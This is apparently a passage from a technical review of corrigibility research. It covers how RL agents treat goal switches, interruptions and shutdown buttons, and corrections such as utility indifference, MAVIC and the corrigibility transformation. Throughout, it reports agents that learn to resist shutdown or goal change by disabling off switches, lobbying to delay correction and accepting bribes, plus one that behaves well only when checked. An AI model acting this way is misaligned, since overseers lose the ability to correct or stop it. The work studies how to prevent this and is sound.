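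This could happen by accident, because a person recording a mid-task switch may know that it is coming and slow down. Researchers could avoid this by surprising the demonstrator, or by training only on what happens after the switch. The training examples that Li, Zhao and colleagues build from ordinary recordings don't have this problem, because the demonstrators had no switch to expect.

Selecting successful runs for training could teach a policy to hedge even if no demonstrator hedges. According to *DeRail*, the self-refining stage of ReSteer trains on complete successful runs, including the part before the switch. Suppose a policy goes straight for the first object in 80% of runs and takes a middle path in 20%, and that switches succeed in 30% of the direct runs and 90% of the middle-path runs. Of every 100 runs, 42 would then succeed, and 18 of those (43%) would have taken the middle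 path. A policy trained only on those successes would take the middle path 43% of the time, and 69% after a second round. In practice researchers mix in ordinary demonstrations, which would weaken the effect. The *DeRail* method avoids it by discarding everything before the switch.

Blocking wouldn't spread in this way, because a run counts as a success only if the robot completes the new task. But choosing runs by their outcome is already a simple form of reward. The reinforcement learning that Yardımcı plans would use reward directly. It needs a way to check whether the robot has done the task, but it doesn't need demonstrations of how to switch.

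## Reinforcement learning with goal changes during the episode

In reinforcement learning, the training program can change the goal at random moments and reward the agent according to whichever goal is currently in its input. The agent learns by trial and error how to respond. An agent that ignores the new goal earns less than one that follows it, a difference that doesn't arise when the goal never changes. But a reward for the whole episode also affects what the agent learns to do before the switch, so it can learn to prepare for a change of goal or to prevent one.

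### How a possible switch changes the value of a state

Suppose the goal changes with probability p at each step, and the program uses current-goal scoring, which counts each step towards the goal in the input at that step. The value of state s under goal g then has two parts:

1. The agent takes an action a, receives the reward R_g, and the world moves to a new state s′.
2. With probability 1 − p the goal is still g, and the rest of the episode is worth V_g(s′). With probability p a new goal g′ arrives, and the rest is worth V_g′(s′).

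Putting these together gives

V_g(s) = max_a E[ R_g + γ( (1 − p) V_g(s′) + p E_g′ V_g′(s′) ) ],

where E_g′ is an average over the goals that might come next. The effect of the switch is easier to see after rearranging:

V_g(s) = max_a E[ R_g + γV_g(s′) + γp( E_g′ V_g′(s′) − V_g(s′) ) ].

Without the last term, this would be the ordinary equation for an agent with one goal. The last term is the gain or loss the agent expects from a switch at this step. It is larger in states that are good for other goals, so the value estimate gives the agent a reason to stay ready for goals it doesn't have yet, even if nobody intended to reward such anticipation.

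If the agent's actions can affect p or the choice of the next goal, the same term gives it an incentive to influence the switch. The agent gains by lowering p if it expects less reward under the new goal, and by raising p if it expects more.

Suppose a robot arm with the goal "apple" has to choose a gripper, and the goal has a 50% chance of changing to "banana" just after the choice. An apple gripper succeeds with 90% of apples and 40% of bananas, which is 65% on average. A general gripper succeeds with 80% of both, so the arm should choose that one, even though its goal is still "apple". If the chance of a change were below 20%, the apple gripper would be better.

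The arm could also have a button that blocks new instructions. Pressing it takes time, which lowers the apple gripper's success rate to 75%, so the general gripper is still the best choice at 80%. But if the general gripper succeeded with fewer than 70% of bananas, its average would fall below 75%, and the arm would do better to press the button and use the apple gripper. The same term in the equation can therefore produce harmless preparation or resistance, depending on how well the arm can prepare.

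Episode length also affects whether an agent changes its goal under current-goal scoring. Carroll and colleagues study simple problems with two reward functions, where a particular action permanently replaces the first with the second. They prove that if the agent can earn more per step after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the episode is long enough. The gains at later steps eventually outweigh the one-time loss from making the change.

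Shorter episodes can therefore remove some incentives to influence the goal, but they can create others. In another of their examples, a recommender system that looks only one step ahead always shows clickbait, because it brings more immediate reward. A system that looks further ahead avoids clickbait, because users who have seen it give later recommendations lower ratings.

None of this arises when each episode has only one goal, because p is then zero and the agent cannot learn that a switch might help or hurt it.

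### Keeping the values of different instructions apart

In *Macro-Action Based Multi-Agent Instruction Following through Value Cancellation*, Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) trained teams of simulated robots that receive instructions at unpredictable times. The robots choose macro-actions that last several steps, such as going to a workbench. They work on a base task when there is no instruction, and a new instruction interrupts whatever they are doing.

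The value of working on the base task then depends on how likely an instruction is and how well the robots would do under it. Lin and colleagues call this cross-contamination. In one demonstration, robots that normally earn reward by pushing boxes sometimes received an instruction not to push any, with a fixed penalty for disobeying. The researchers varied the penalty and the probability of the instruction, but found no setting that gave both high compliance and a high score on the base task. A mild penalty doesn't make the robots obey, and a severe one can stop them from pushing boxes even when they haven't received the instruction.

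Their method, MAVIC (Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance), adjusts the reward at a switch. When the instruction changes from c to c′, the reward becomes

R′ = R_c + γ[ V(s′, c) − V(s′, c′) ].

The correction works in three steps:

1. The usual update adds γV(s′, c′), the discounted value of the next state under the new instruction.
2. The corrected reward subtracts the same amount, so the two cancel.
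3. What remains is R_c + γV(s′, c), which is the target the program would have used if the instruction had stayed the same.

If we put the corrected reward into the value equation, every term containing p cancels:

V_c(s) = max_a E[ R_c + γV_c(s′) ].

The robots still go through switches and practise following the new instruction, but they estimate the value of their actions before a switch as if it would not come. Lin and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the corrected problem is also optimal for each instruction on its own.

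The theorem doesn't restrict how instructions arrive, and in the mathematical model the probability of a new instruction can depend on what the robots do. An optimal robot would therefore gain nothing by blocking or provoking an instruction. Lin and colleagues designed the correction to improve performance and did not test whether it removes the incentive to block or provoke instructions.

The theorem assumes that the values in the correction are exact. In practice, a neural network has to estimate these values, including the value of continuing with an instruction that no longer applies, from what each robot has observed. Lin and colleagues warn that the correction can become noisy when robots see only part of the scene or instructions are rare. The theorem also describes optimal policies, which training may not find.

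### What happened in three cooperative games

Lin and colleagues tested MAVIC in three games:

- In *Box Pushing*, two robots earn 300 points by pushing a large box together. An instruction might send them to the small boxes instead.
- In *Warehouse*, three robots bring tools to three people, and an instruction can change which tool someone needs next.
- In *Overcooked*, three robots and a human prepare food in a small kitchen. An instruction might ask for lettuce or forbid the robots to use the left cutting board.

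The experiments compared MAVIC with three other ways of training: naive training, which has the same switches but no correction; training on one instruction per episode; and training without instructions. The base score measures performance when no instructions arrive, and compliance is the share of instructions the robots followed when instructions arrived at random. The results are averages over five training runs.

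| Training | Box Pushing: base score | Compliance | Warehouse: base score | Compliance | Overcooked: base score | Compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAVIC | 288 | 99% | 439 | 93% | 122 | 99% |
| Naive | 271 | 5% | 359 | 92% | 3.6 | 93% |
| One instruction per episode | 268 | 6% | 454 | 86% | 104 | 99% |
| No instructions | 290 | – | 474 | – | 152 | – |

The 99% figure for MAVIC in Box Pushing comes from the paper's discussion of that game. The results table in one version of the paper lists 50%, which would still be far above the other two methods.

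In Overcooked, naive training ruined the robots' performance on the base task. Robots lost many points, for example 50, for using something an instruction had forbidden. They learned to avoid the tomato and the left cutting board even when no instruction was in force, so they couldn't make the dishes. One explanation, based on the value equation, is that a robot using the tomato when a ban arrives is in a bad position, so it does better to avoid tomatoes beforehand.

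However, anticipation may not be the whole explanation. In some training runs, the robots had only one instruction per episode, and so no switch to anticipate, but they also avoided the sometimes-forbidden items when no ban applied. The network may have failed to distinguish between having a ban and having none.

The Box Pushing results suggest that the robots may need both experience of switches and separate values for different instructions. Naive training includes switches but mixes the values, while training on one instruction per episode keeps the values separate but includes no switches. Both methods led to almost no compliance. MAVIC, which provides switches and separate values, did much better. Lin and colleagues point out that a robot that starts an episode with the instruction "don't move" never leaves its starting area, so it can't learn to stop in the middle of a job. The robots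 that learned by imitation had a similar gap in their data.

Other methods beat MAVIC on some measures. In Overcooked, following instructions still lowered MAVIC's base score, which was 20% below that of the robots trained without instructions. In Warehouse, training on one instruction per episode gave a slightly higher base score than MAVIC but lower compliance. Naive training nearly matched MAVIC's compliance there, probably because the instructions only changed the order of deliveries. When the old and new goals have similar values, the switch term in the equation is small, so there is little to correct.

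Compliance also depended on whether the robots recognised the instruction. They followed unfamiliar phrasings such as "i will get plate 1" at least 99% of the time. But they responded to every impossible request, such as "fly", with the same macro-action.

### Why the old value has to be restored

A simpler correction would remove the new instruction's value at a switch without replacing it. The program would then value a switch as if the episode ended there.

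The equation becomes

V_c(s) = max_a E[ R_c + γ(1 − p) V_c(s′) ],

so each step of delay makes a reward less valuable than the discount factor alone would. If p is 0.1, a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% of what it would otherwise. Jobs that take many steps, such as fetching and delivering a tool, may then seem hardly worth starting.

This version also gives the agent a strong incentive to resist the goal change. The table shows the value of each option in the gripper example when the chance of a switch is 50%.

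| Value used after a switch | Apple gripper | General gripper | Block, then apple gripper | Best choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The new goal's value (naive training) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 | General gripper |
| The old goal's value (MAVIC) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Apple gripper |
| Zero | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Block |

Using zero would teach the arm that a switch takes away all the reward it could still have earned, even if the engineer only wanted to stop the values from mixing. Restoring the old value removes the incentive to block the switch but leaves the arm unprepared for bananas.

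### How Q-learning and Sarsa treat interruptions

Agents that receive the same rewards can learn different behaviour if their learning algorithms value the next state differently. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines this effect when an operator sometimes overrides an agent's actions, for instance by pressing a red button.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it indoors to protect it, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns this will stay indoors.

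Q-learning and Sarsa are two algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a_next), where a_next is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the program records the shutdown as an action that replaced the robot's own choice. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value however often it rains, so the robot keeps going outside. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

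Q-learning is called *off-policy* because it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is *on-policy*, so it learns the value of what the agent does, including anything the operator forces it to do.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as well as possible assuming it will never be interrupted again. This is a stronger property than interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that an operator can make any policy interruptible by overriding its actions, but doing so may change what the agent learns.

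"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the operator can't begin by interrupting every time a given situation arises, but the probability of interruption can gradually approach 1.

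Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, which can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. They leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The operator would want the agent to leave its work in good order before such a shutdown, but not to resist it.

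### Off switches, whisky and a supervisor

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks in a small grid. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square and lost 1 point at every step. Its path led through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption froze it until the end of the episode. It could take a longer route to step on a button that disabled the interruption.

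A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm based on Q-learning, did not, but this result depended on which move the program recorded during an interruption. When the agent chose to move left and the interruption forced a different move, the program recorded the forced move, and Rainbow learned from that. If the program had recorded the chosen move, Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails in the corridor, which is a reason to use the button.

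Small experiments with agents that had one fixed goal suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore interruptions and on-policy algorithms don't. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this is the wrong distinction. It tested two on-policy versions of Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa, which updates on the next action that is carried out, and Virtual Sarsa, which updates on an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Only Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the off switch.

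| Algorithm | How it values what comes next | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of the whole policy | Yes | No |

The last column comes from a grid with a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. Algorithms that ignored an operator's interference also ignored the damage the agent did to itself by drinking.

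Langlois and Everitt also built a test in which the agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, either properly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, the agent earns 0 for doing the task properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, it earns 2 or 3, respectively. When the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, with a penalty of 3.

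Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught. Those trained with Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where no one intervened. Evolution strategies, which select whole policies by their total reward, produced an agent that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, even though their agents receive less reward, because their failures reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

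### Does this apply to a change of goal?

The result for Q-learning doesn't directly apply to goal switches. An interruption overrides the agent's action without changing its observations. After a goal switch, the agent still chooses its own actions, but its observation contains a different goal.

If the program treats the goal as part of the state, a goal switch is a change of state like any other. Q-learning then calculates the next state's value using the best action for the new goal, which gives the equation at the start of this section. The agent learns to anticipate switches, and to influence them if it can. An engineer who chose Q-learning because it ignores interruptions might therefore find that it doesn't ignore goal switches.

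The outcome depends on which goal and which action the program uses to value the state after a switch. Suppose the arm's goal has just changed from "apple" to "banana":

- If the program uses the new goal, the arm learns to anticipate the switch.
- If it uses the old goal and the best action for that goal, the arm learns as if the switch had not happened. This gives the same target as MAVIC.
- If it uses the old goal and the action the arm actually takes, the first movement towards the banana counts as a mistake in fetching the apple. The arm then has a reason to avoid the switch.

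Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar division for agents whose reward function can change. Some versions of Sarsa may naturally account for how a change will alter their later actions, while Q-learning may naturally ignore this.

A standard goal-conditioned program, such as the one Serris and colleagues describe, stores one goal with each step and also uses that goal to value the next state. If someone added goal switches to its episodes, a Q-learning agent like this might ignore them when valuing its earlier actions, even without a special correction. This would hold only if each update looked just one step ahead. Leike and colleagues restricted Rainbow to one-step updates because it quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step updates.

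Policy-gradient methods, including A2C, make an action more likely when more reward than expected follows it. If that reward includes what the agent earns after a goal switch, these methods can teach the agent to anticipate or resist the switch. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Lin and colleagues added MAVIC to a method of this type, which suggests that a correction is possible for goal switches.

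Yardımcı plans to train robots, also with a policy-gradient method. The robot will earn 0.5 for each instruction it fulfils while that instruction is in its input, and another 1 if the last instruction is fulfilled at the end of the episode. A robot that follows a switch and completes the new task earns 1.5. If it also finishes the old task before the switch, it earns 2, so the reward encourages it to hurry. Yardımcı expects the training to make robots follow more switches without doing worse when their instruction stays the same. If they do get worse, Yardımcı suggests the cause may be the mixing of values that Lin and colleagues describe.

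### The missing test of resistance

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a goal-conditioned agent a way to block or influence its own goal input. In Lin and colleagues' games, instructions arrived at random regardless of what the robots did, and Yardımcı's planned switches come at set times. The closest test is in *Corrigibility Transformation*, where an agent in a grid can push buttons to disable shutdown signals, but its goal of reaching a particular square never changes.

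The Overcooked kitchen would be a good place to run the missing experiment. Researchers could add a button that takes a few steps to reach and silences the human for the rest of the episode. Naively trained robots should learn to press it if bans reduce their reward more than the detour does. Robots trained with the zero-value correction should press it more readily, because every switch would seem to eliminate all their future reward. MAVIC robots should not press it. If they did, one likely cause would be errors in their value estimates, since the correction is only as accurate as those estimates.

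## Objectives designed to accept goal changes

The correction that Lin and colleagues apply at a goal switch has the same form as *utility indifference*, an older proposal for AI systems that might resist shutdown. Both replace the new goal's value with the old goal's value, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing the change. An agent built this way can still go wrong in other ways, and most later work is aimed at fixing those faults.

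### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A capable system would take control of the detonator, or of the person, before betraying anyone. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful betrayal, disarming the explosives would only add steps that could fail, so it would probably leave them alone.

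An engineer doesn't have to understand the system's goals to arrange this. Let u be its utility function, and let X be a chance event that sets off the explosives if X = 1 and leaves them alone if X = 0. Among worlds with the same history up to X, let U₁ be the average utility when X = 1 and U₀ the average when X = 0. The engineer replaces u with a function v that differs from it only in worlds where X = 1. There,

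v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The average of v is now U₀ for both outcomes. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of an explosion.

*Indifference utility functions* gives the version for a change of goal. If someone presses a button and the agent's goal changes, the agent scores its new goal plus a compensation

C = E[U_old | press, no change] − E[U_new | press, change].

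The button should have a small chance of failing, because otherwise the first average would describe an impossible event.

The robot arm has time for four deliveries, and its goal will change from "apple" to "banana" after the first. The bananas are so far away that it could deliver only one. Under current-goal scoring, the arm scores 2 if it does nothing and 3 if it first presses the button that blocks new instructions. With compensation, the switch adds 3 − 1 = 2, because the arm could have delivered three more apples but can deliver only one banana. Doing nothing then scores 4, and blocking still scores 3.

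The compensation can also be negative. If the arm turns the dial that changes "banana" to "touch the table", it can touch the table ten times, so the compensation is 3 − 10 = −7. This reduces its total from 10 to 3, so it has no reason to choose an easy goal for itself. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses indifference for a similar purpose in agents that learn their values from people. Without it, these agents have a motive to manipulate what they will learn.

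Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe the result as a seamless transition between reward functions, in which the agent acts as if it did not anticipate the change. An agent behaves the same way when its episode is scored as if no switch would come.

The 2010 paper also warns that the method fails if the agent works out that X = 0 is impossible, because calculating U₀ then means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore prefers X to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. The correction also leaves out worlds in which X never happens. A system that rewrites itself might raise the value of betrayal in those worlds, which would defeat the purpose of the correction.

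### Where indifference falls short

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it shouldn't deceive its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, the system should repair it or at least tell its programmers. It should also stay correctable when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

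To study this in miniature, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button and ask for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

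A fixed reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to influence whether it is shut down. If normal work is worth 4 and shutdown is worth 1, the agent gains by protecting itself from the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 10, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for interfering with the button, because the agent would still gain by finding a kind of interference that the penalty doesn't cover.

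They then try indifference. In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a final action. Without a press, it scores its normal utility U_N. After a press, it scores a shutdown utility U_S plus a compensation

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The compensation doesn't depend on the final action, so after a press the agent does what U_S favours and shuts down. Before that, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and believes that nobody will press the button. This removes the incentive to spend resources on a blocking device, but it also causes most of the method's faults.

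An agent that is indifferent to goal changes will give up nothing to prevent one or to keep one possible. If the arm's microphone cable comes loose, and plugging it back in would take a second away from fetching apples, the arm leaves it unplugged. The next instruction then won't reach the arm, even though it hasn't resisted a goal change.

The agents it builds are a bigger problem. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software to control heavy construction machinery. Suppose that leaving out the code that responds to shutdown adds 1 unit of normal utility but reduces shutdown utility after a press by 1,000 units. The compensation then rises by 1,001 units, with 1,000 offsetting the loss in shutdown utility and 1 matching the gain in normal utility. The agent gains 1 unit whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves out the code.

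The compensation can also reward an agent for "managing the news". Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. Before the toss, it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the average score without a press would be 10. After tails, the compensation would bring the agent's score up to match, so building the arm is worth 10. Soares and colleagues warn that in more complex settings, such an agent might take wild gambles and shut itself down after all but the best outcomes.

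Resistance can also return if the agent's compensation is based on a poorly chosen comparison. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets the compensation to the reward the agent would expect once it has reached the button. The agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button. The paper suggests setting the compensation to the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

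Not all researchers accept the five requirements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause the button to be pressed, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The same could apply to a goal switch. For example, a freight agent that finds its instructions would lead it to commit fraud should probably ask for different ones.

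### Using goal protection to preserve correction

Soares and colleagues modelled an agent whose utility function nothing in the world could alter, so the agent had no reason to protect it. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) puts the reward function inside a simulated world where the agent and other forces can rewrite it. Like the "realistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues, this agent usually protects its reward function from change. That function includes the part that determines what the agent does after a button press, so the incentive that normally makes an agent resist a new goal helps keep it willing to accept one.

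The simulated agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 for each petrol car. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for people to press the button earlier or later. In runs of 25 steps, the uncorrected agent delayed the press whenever it had any lobbying power, and with enough power it delayed the press for the entire run.

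Holtman's correction is a single payment at the moment of the press:

f = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

Here x is the agent's situation at that moment, and V_N and V_S are the values of continuing from x under the normal and post-button reward functions. With this correction, the agent no longer lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power shown. It built petrol cars until the button press and electric cars afterwards.

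Because both values start from the agent's actual situation, pressing the button can't cancel a bet that the agent has already lost. Holtman simulated a bet that would either double one step's production or reduce it to zero, with a mechanism that pressed the button after a loss. Under a version of Soares and colleagues' formula, the agent took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning, but under Holtman's formula it refused unless the chance was at least 50%.

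The agent still has an incentive to tamper with the button if that helps its normal work. When pressing or disabling the button reduced that step's production by 1%, the agent left it alone. When tampering made no difference to production, the agent was indifferent, and when tampering raised production by 1%, it either pressed or disabled the button. Indifference therefore prevents tampering only if tampering leaves the agent worse off. Holtman suggests requiring regular signed messages from an operations centre and treating a missing message as a press, so that the agent would have to steal or crack a secret key to keep its old goal.

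An outsider can also bribe the agent to give up its correction. In one simulation, the agent deleted the correction in return for six petrol cars and then began lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe had to be 5,006 cars. But too large a penalty could lead an agent to devote heavy resources to protecting against unlikely events such as meteorite strikes, or to give in to anyone who threatened to rewrite its reward function.

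Subtracting V_S creates a stranger fault. The agent can increase the correction it receives by lowering V_S, without reducing its real production. Holtman found that it would build a device that sabotages electric car production when it detects the post-button reward function standing alone inside the agent. That condition occurs only in the calculation of V_S, because the real agent keeps its full reward function after the press. A revised correction removes this incentive by keeping the full reward function in the agent when calculating both values.

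An agent that protects its own reward function may still build equipment that can't be stopped. When the corrected agent could buy a second petrol line with or without a stop signal at the same price, it was indifferent between the two. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 at every step where a minimum value for the post-button goal was no longer achievable, and the agent then chose the line with the stop signal. The penalty wouldn't apply to a line that made only petrol engines, because the post-button reward function counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer equipment they can stop and redirect even without the penalty, since they may need it for other tasks.

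### Rewarding an action as if the agent refused updates

*Corrigibility Transformation*, which Rubi Hudson released in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, begins by letting the agent refuse an update without penalty. Although operators want the agent to accept updates, this option makes blocking devices pointless, because an agent that can refuse the instruction "banana" has no reason to spend time pressing a button to keep it out.

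The transformation then removes the reason to refuse. Each of the agent's choices consists of an ordinary action a and a decision i, where i = 1 means accepting any update that arrives during the action and i = 0 means refusing it. If the original goal is G, the transformed reward is

R_C(s, a, i) = Q_G(s, a, refuse) + δi.

Q_G(s, a, refuse) is the total future reward under G that the agent predicts if it takes action a, refuses updates and keeps pursuing G. The agent receives this amount whether it refuses or accepts, and the small bonus δ breaks the tie in favour of accepting.

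For the arm with a lasting apple goal, and with δ set to 0.1, the choices before the first delivery are:

| Choice | Apples it would deliver | Transformed reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fetch an apple, refuse updates | 4 | 4.0 |
| Fetch an apple, accept updates | 1 | 4.1 |
| Press the blocking button, refuse updates | 3 | 3.0 |
| Press the blocking button, accept updates | 3 | 3.1 |

The arm does best by fetching the apple and accepting the switch, even though it correctly predicts that accepting will leave it with one apple. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

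The agent also has to be *myopic*, meaning it cares only about the reward for its present choice (γ = 0). Otherwise it would have a reason to protect its future transformed rewards. If the arm keeps its goal, it can expect rewards of 3.1, 2.1 and 1.1 for its next three deliveries. An agent that counted these too would give up a bonus of 0.1 to keep them. A myopic arm still takes later apples into account, because Q_G already includes them.

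In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a plain-language account of the method, Hudson explains that even a myopic agent would avoid updates if it were rewarded with ordinary value predictions. Those predictions are the apple counts in the table, where pressing the button (3) beats accepting the switch (1). To remove this incentive, the predictions have to be calculated as if the agent refuses the update.

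The program gives the agent its reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out. Any change the action makes to the agent's goal, or to the network that predicts values, therefore comes too late to increase the reward. Hudson proves that this removes the agent's incentive to choose a new goal for itself.

### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would always stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels no longer changed the goal. This means that the prospect of an update doesn't influence those actions.

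In the main theorem, Hudson proves that the transformed version of any "basic" goal is corrigible, and that until the first update signal, an agent with the transformed goal can do as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues it directly. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better, and that the agent has no reason to avoid actions that an update might cut short.

A goal is *basic* if its reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. "Deliver apples" is basic, but "remain an apple-fetcher" isn't. The transformation can't remove a desire to stay the same if that desire is part of the goal itself.

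The performance result also requires the rest of the world to respond to an action in the same way regardless of the agent's goal, except that the agent's goal may be more likely to persist. A supplier who bargains differently with an agent known to accept updates would violate this condition. Hudson expects such violations to help corrigible agents more often than hurt them, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them.

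Like Holtman's correction, the transformation doesn't discourage interference that leaves the agent no worse off. If two equally quick routes lead to the apple and one knocks out the microphone, the arm has no reason to prefer the other. Hudson advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

An extended version covers agents that the first agent creates. The first agent can also refuse updates to them without penalty, so it gains nothing by making them impossible to correct. If it creates an agent without the same property, it incurs a penalty larger than anything it could gain. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents. Nobody has a full definition of what counts as creating an agent, and Hudson suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible.

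### Fruit pickers and shutdown signals

Hudson tested the method in two small grids. In one, the fruit world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised. When the agent picked a supervised piece, there was a 90% chance of an update, which replaced the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. The table shows averages over 32 training runs in the version with the most fruit. Fruit is counted only until the agent accepts an update.

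| Learner | Ripe fruit picked | Supervised fruit picked | Episodes with update rejected | Episodes with update accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 8.09 | 7.82 | 94.8% | 5.1% |
| Unable to reject updates | 5.44 | 0.33 | 0% | 30.0% |
| Large reward for updates | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0% | 96.4% |
| Transformed goal | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0% | 97.7% |

The standard learner picked supervised fruit freely because it could reject the updates that followed. Without the ability to reject updates, the agent learned to avoid supervised fruit almost entirely rather than accept them, and the amount of ripe fruit it picked fell by a third. Some of that drop was probably due to poor learning, since the best strategy would have been to avoid supervised fruit and pick more of the rest.

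This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to prevent a change of goal. The agent has no goal input and the update replaces its whole policy, so this isn't quite a goal switch. But the agent learned to prevent the change even though doing so had a drawback, while the robots in Li and colleagues' experiments never had the chance to learn this.

When fruit was plentiful, a large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation, but in the version with the least fruit, acceptance fell to 74%, compared with 95% for the transformed goal. The agent with the large reward also tended to pass over ripe fruit beside it while searching for a supervised piece that might trigger an update.

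The shutdown world extends the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues. On the way to its target, the agent crosses two squares that can each shut it down, one through a designated channel and the other through an undesignated one. Each square has its own button that disables it. The agent should disable only the undesignated channel and accept a shutdown through the designated one.

With both squares active, the agent with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, compared with 6% for the standard learner. The signal came only 90% of the time, so 89% was close to the maximum. An agent that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the button for the designated channel in 62.5% of runs. When that channel was already disabled, the agent with the transformed goal reached its target every time, so accepting shutdown hadn't made it worse at the task.

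Hudson also gave language models a transformed goal in their prompts, and this greatly reduced their attempts to avoid shutdown.

### What indifference costs

As in the machine example, an agent that ignores the next goal doesn't prepare for it. At step 6, just before the button press, Holtman's corrected agent interrupted production to double its capacity for petrol cars, which it then never used. It also passed up an upgrade that would have raised its output of electric cars from 10 per step to 20. That would have yielded 80 extra electric cars in the eight steps after the press, but before the press the agent valued 20 electric cars no more than 10 petrol cars.

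The agent may also fail to keep what it will need for the new goal. In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent could prevent a breakdown of its electric car production by giving up one petrol car. It didn't, so after the button press it built electric cars for three steps and then had to stop. With the penalty of 10,000, it gave up the petrol car. To set such a penalty, designers must know in advance what the agent will need for the new goal, which may be possible for shutdown but is much harder when the next instruction could be almost anything.

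*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can make an agent obey shutdown instructions, but only by assuming that nothing the agent does beforehand will leave it unable to obey. An indifferent agent has no reason to preserve that ability. The transformed goal has a similar weakness, because it scores each action as if the agent will refuse every update. The arm would sweep the bananas off the table if that got it to its apple a moment sooner, and would then accept an instruction to fetch a banana even though none were left on the table.

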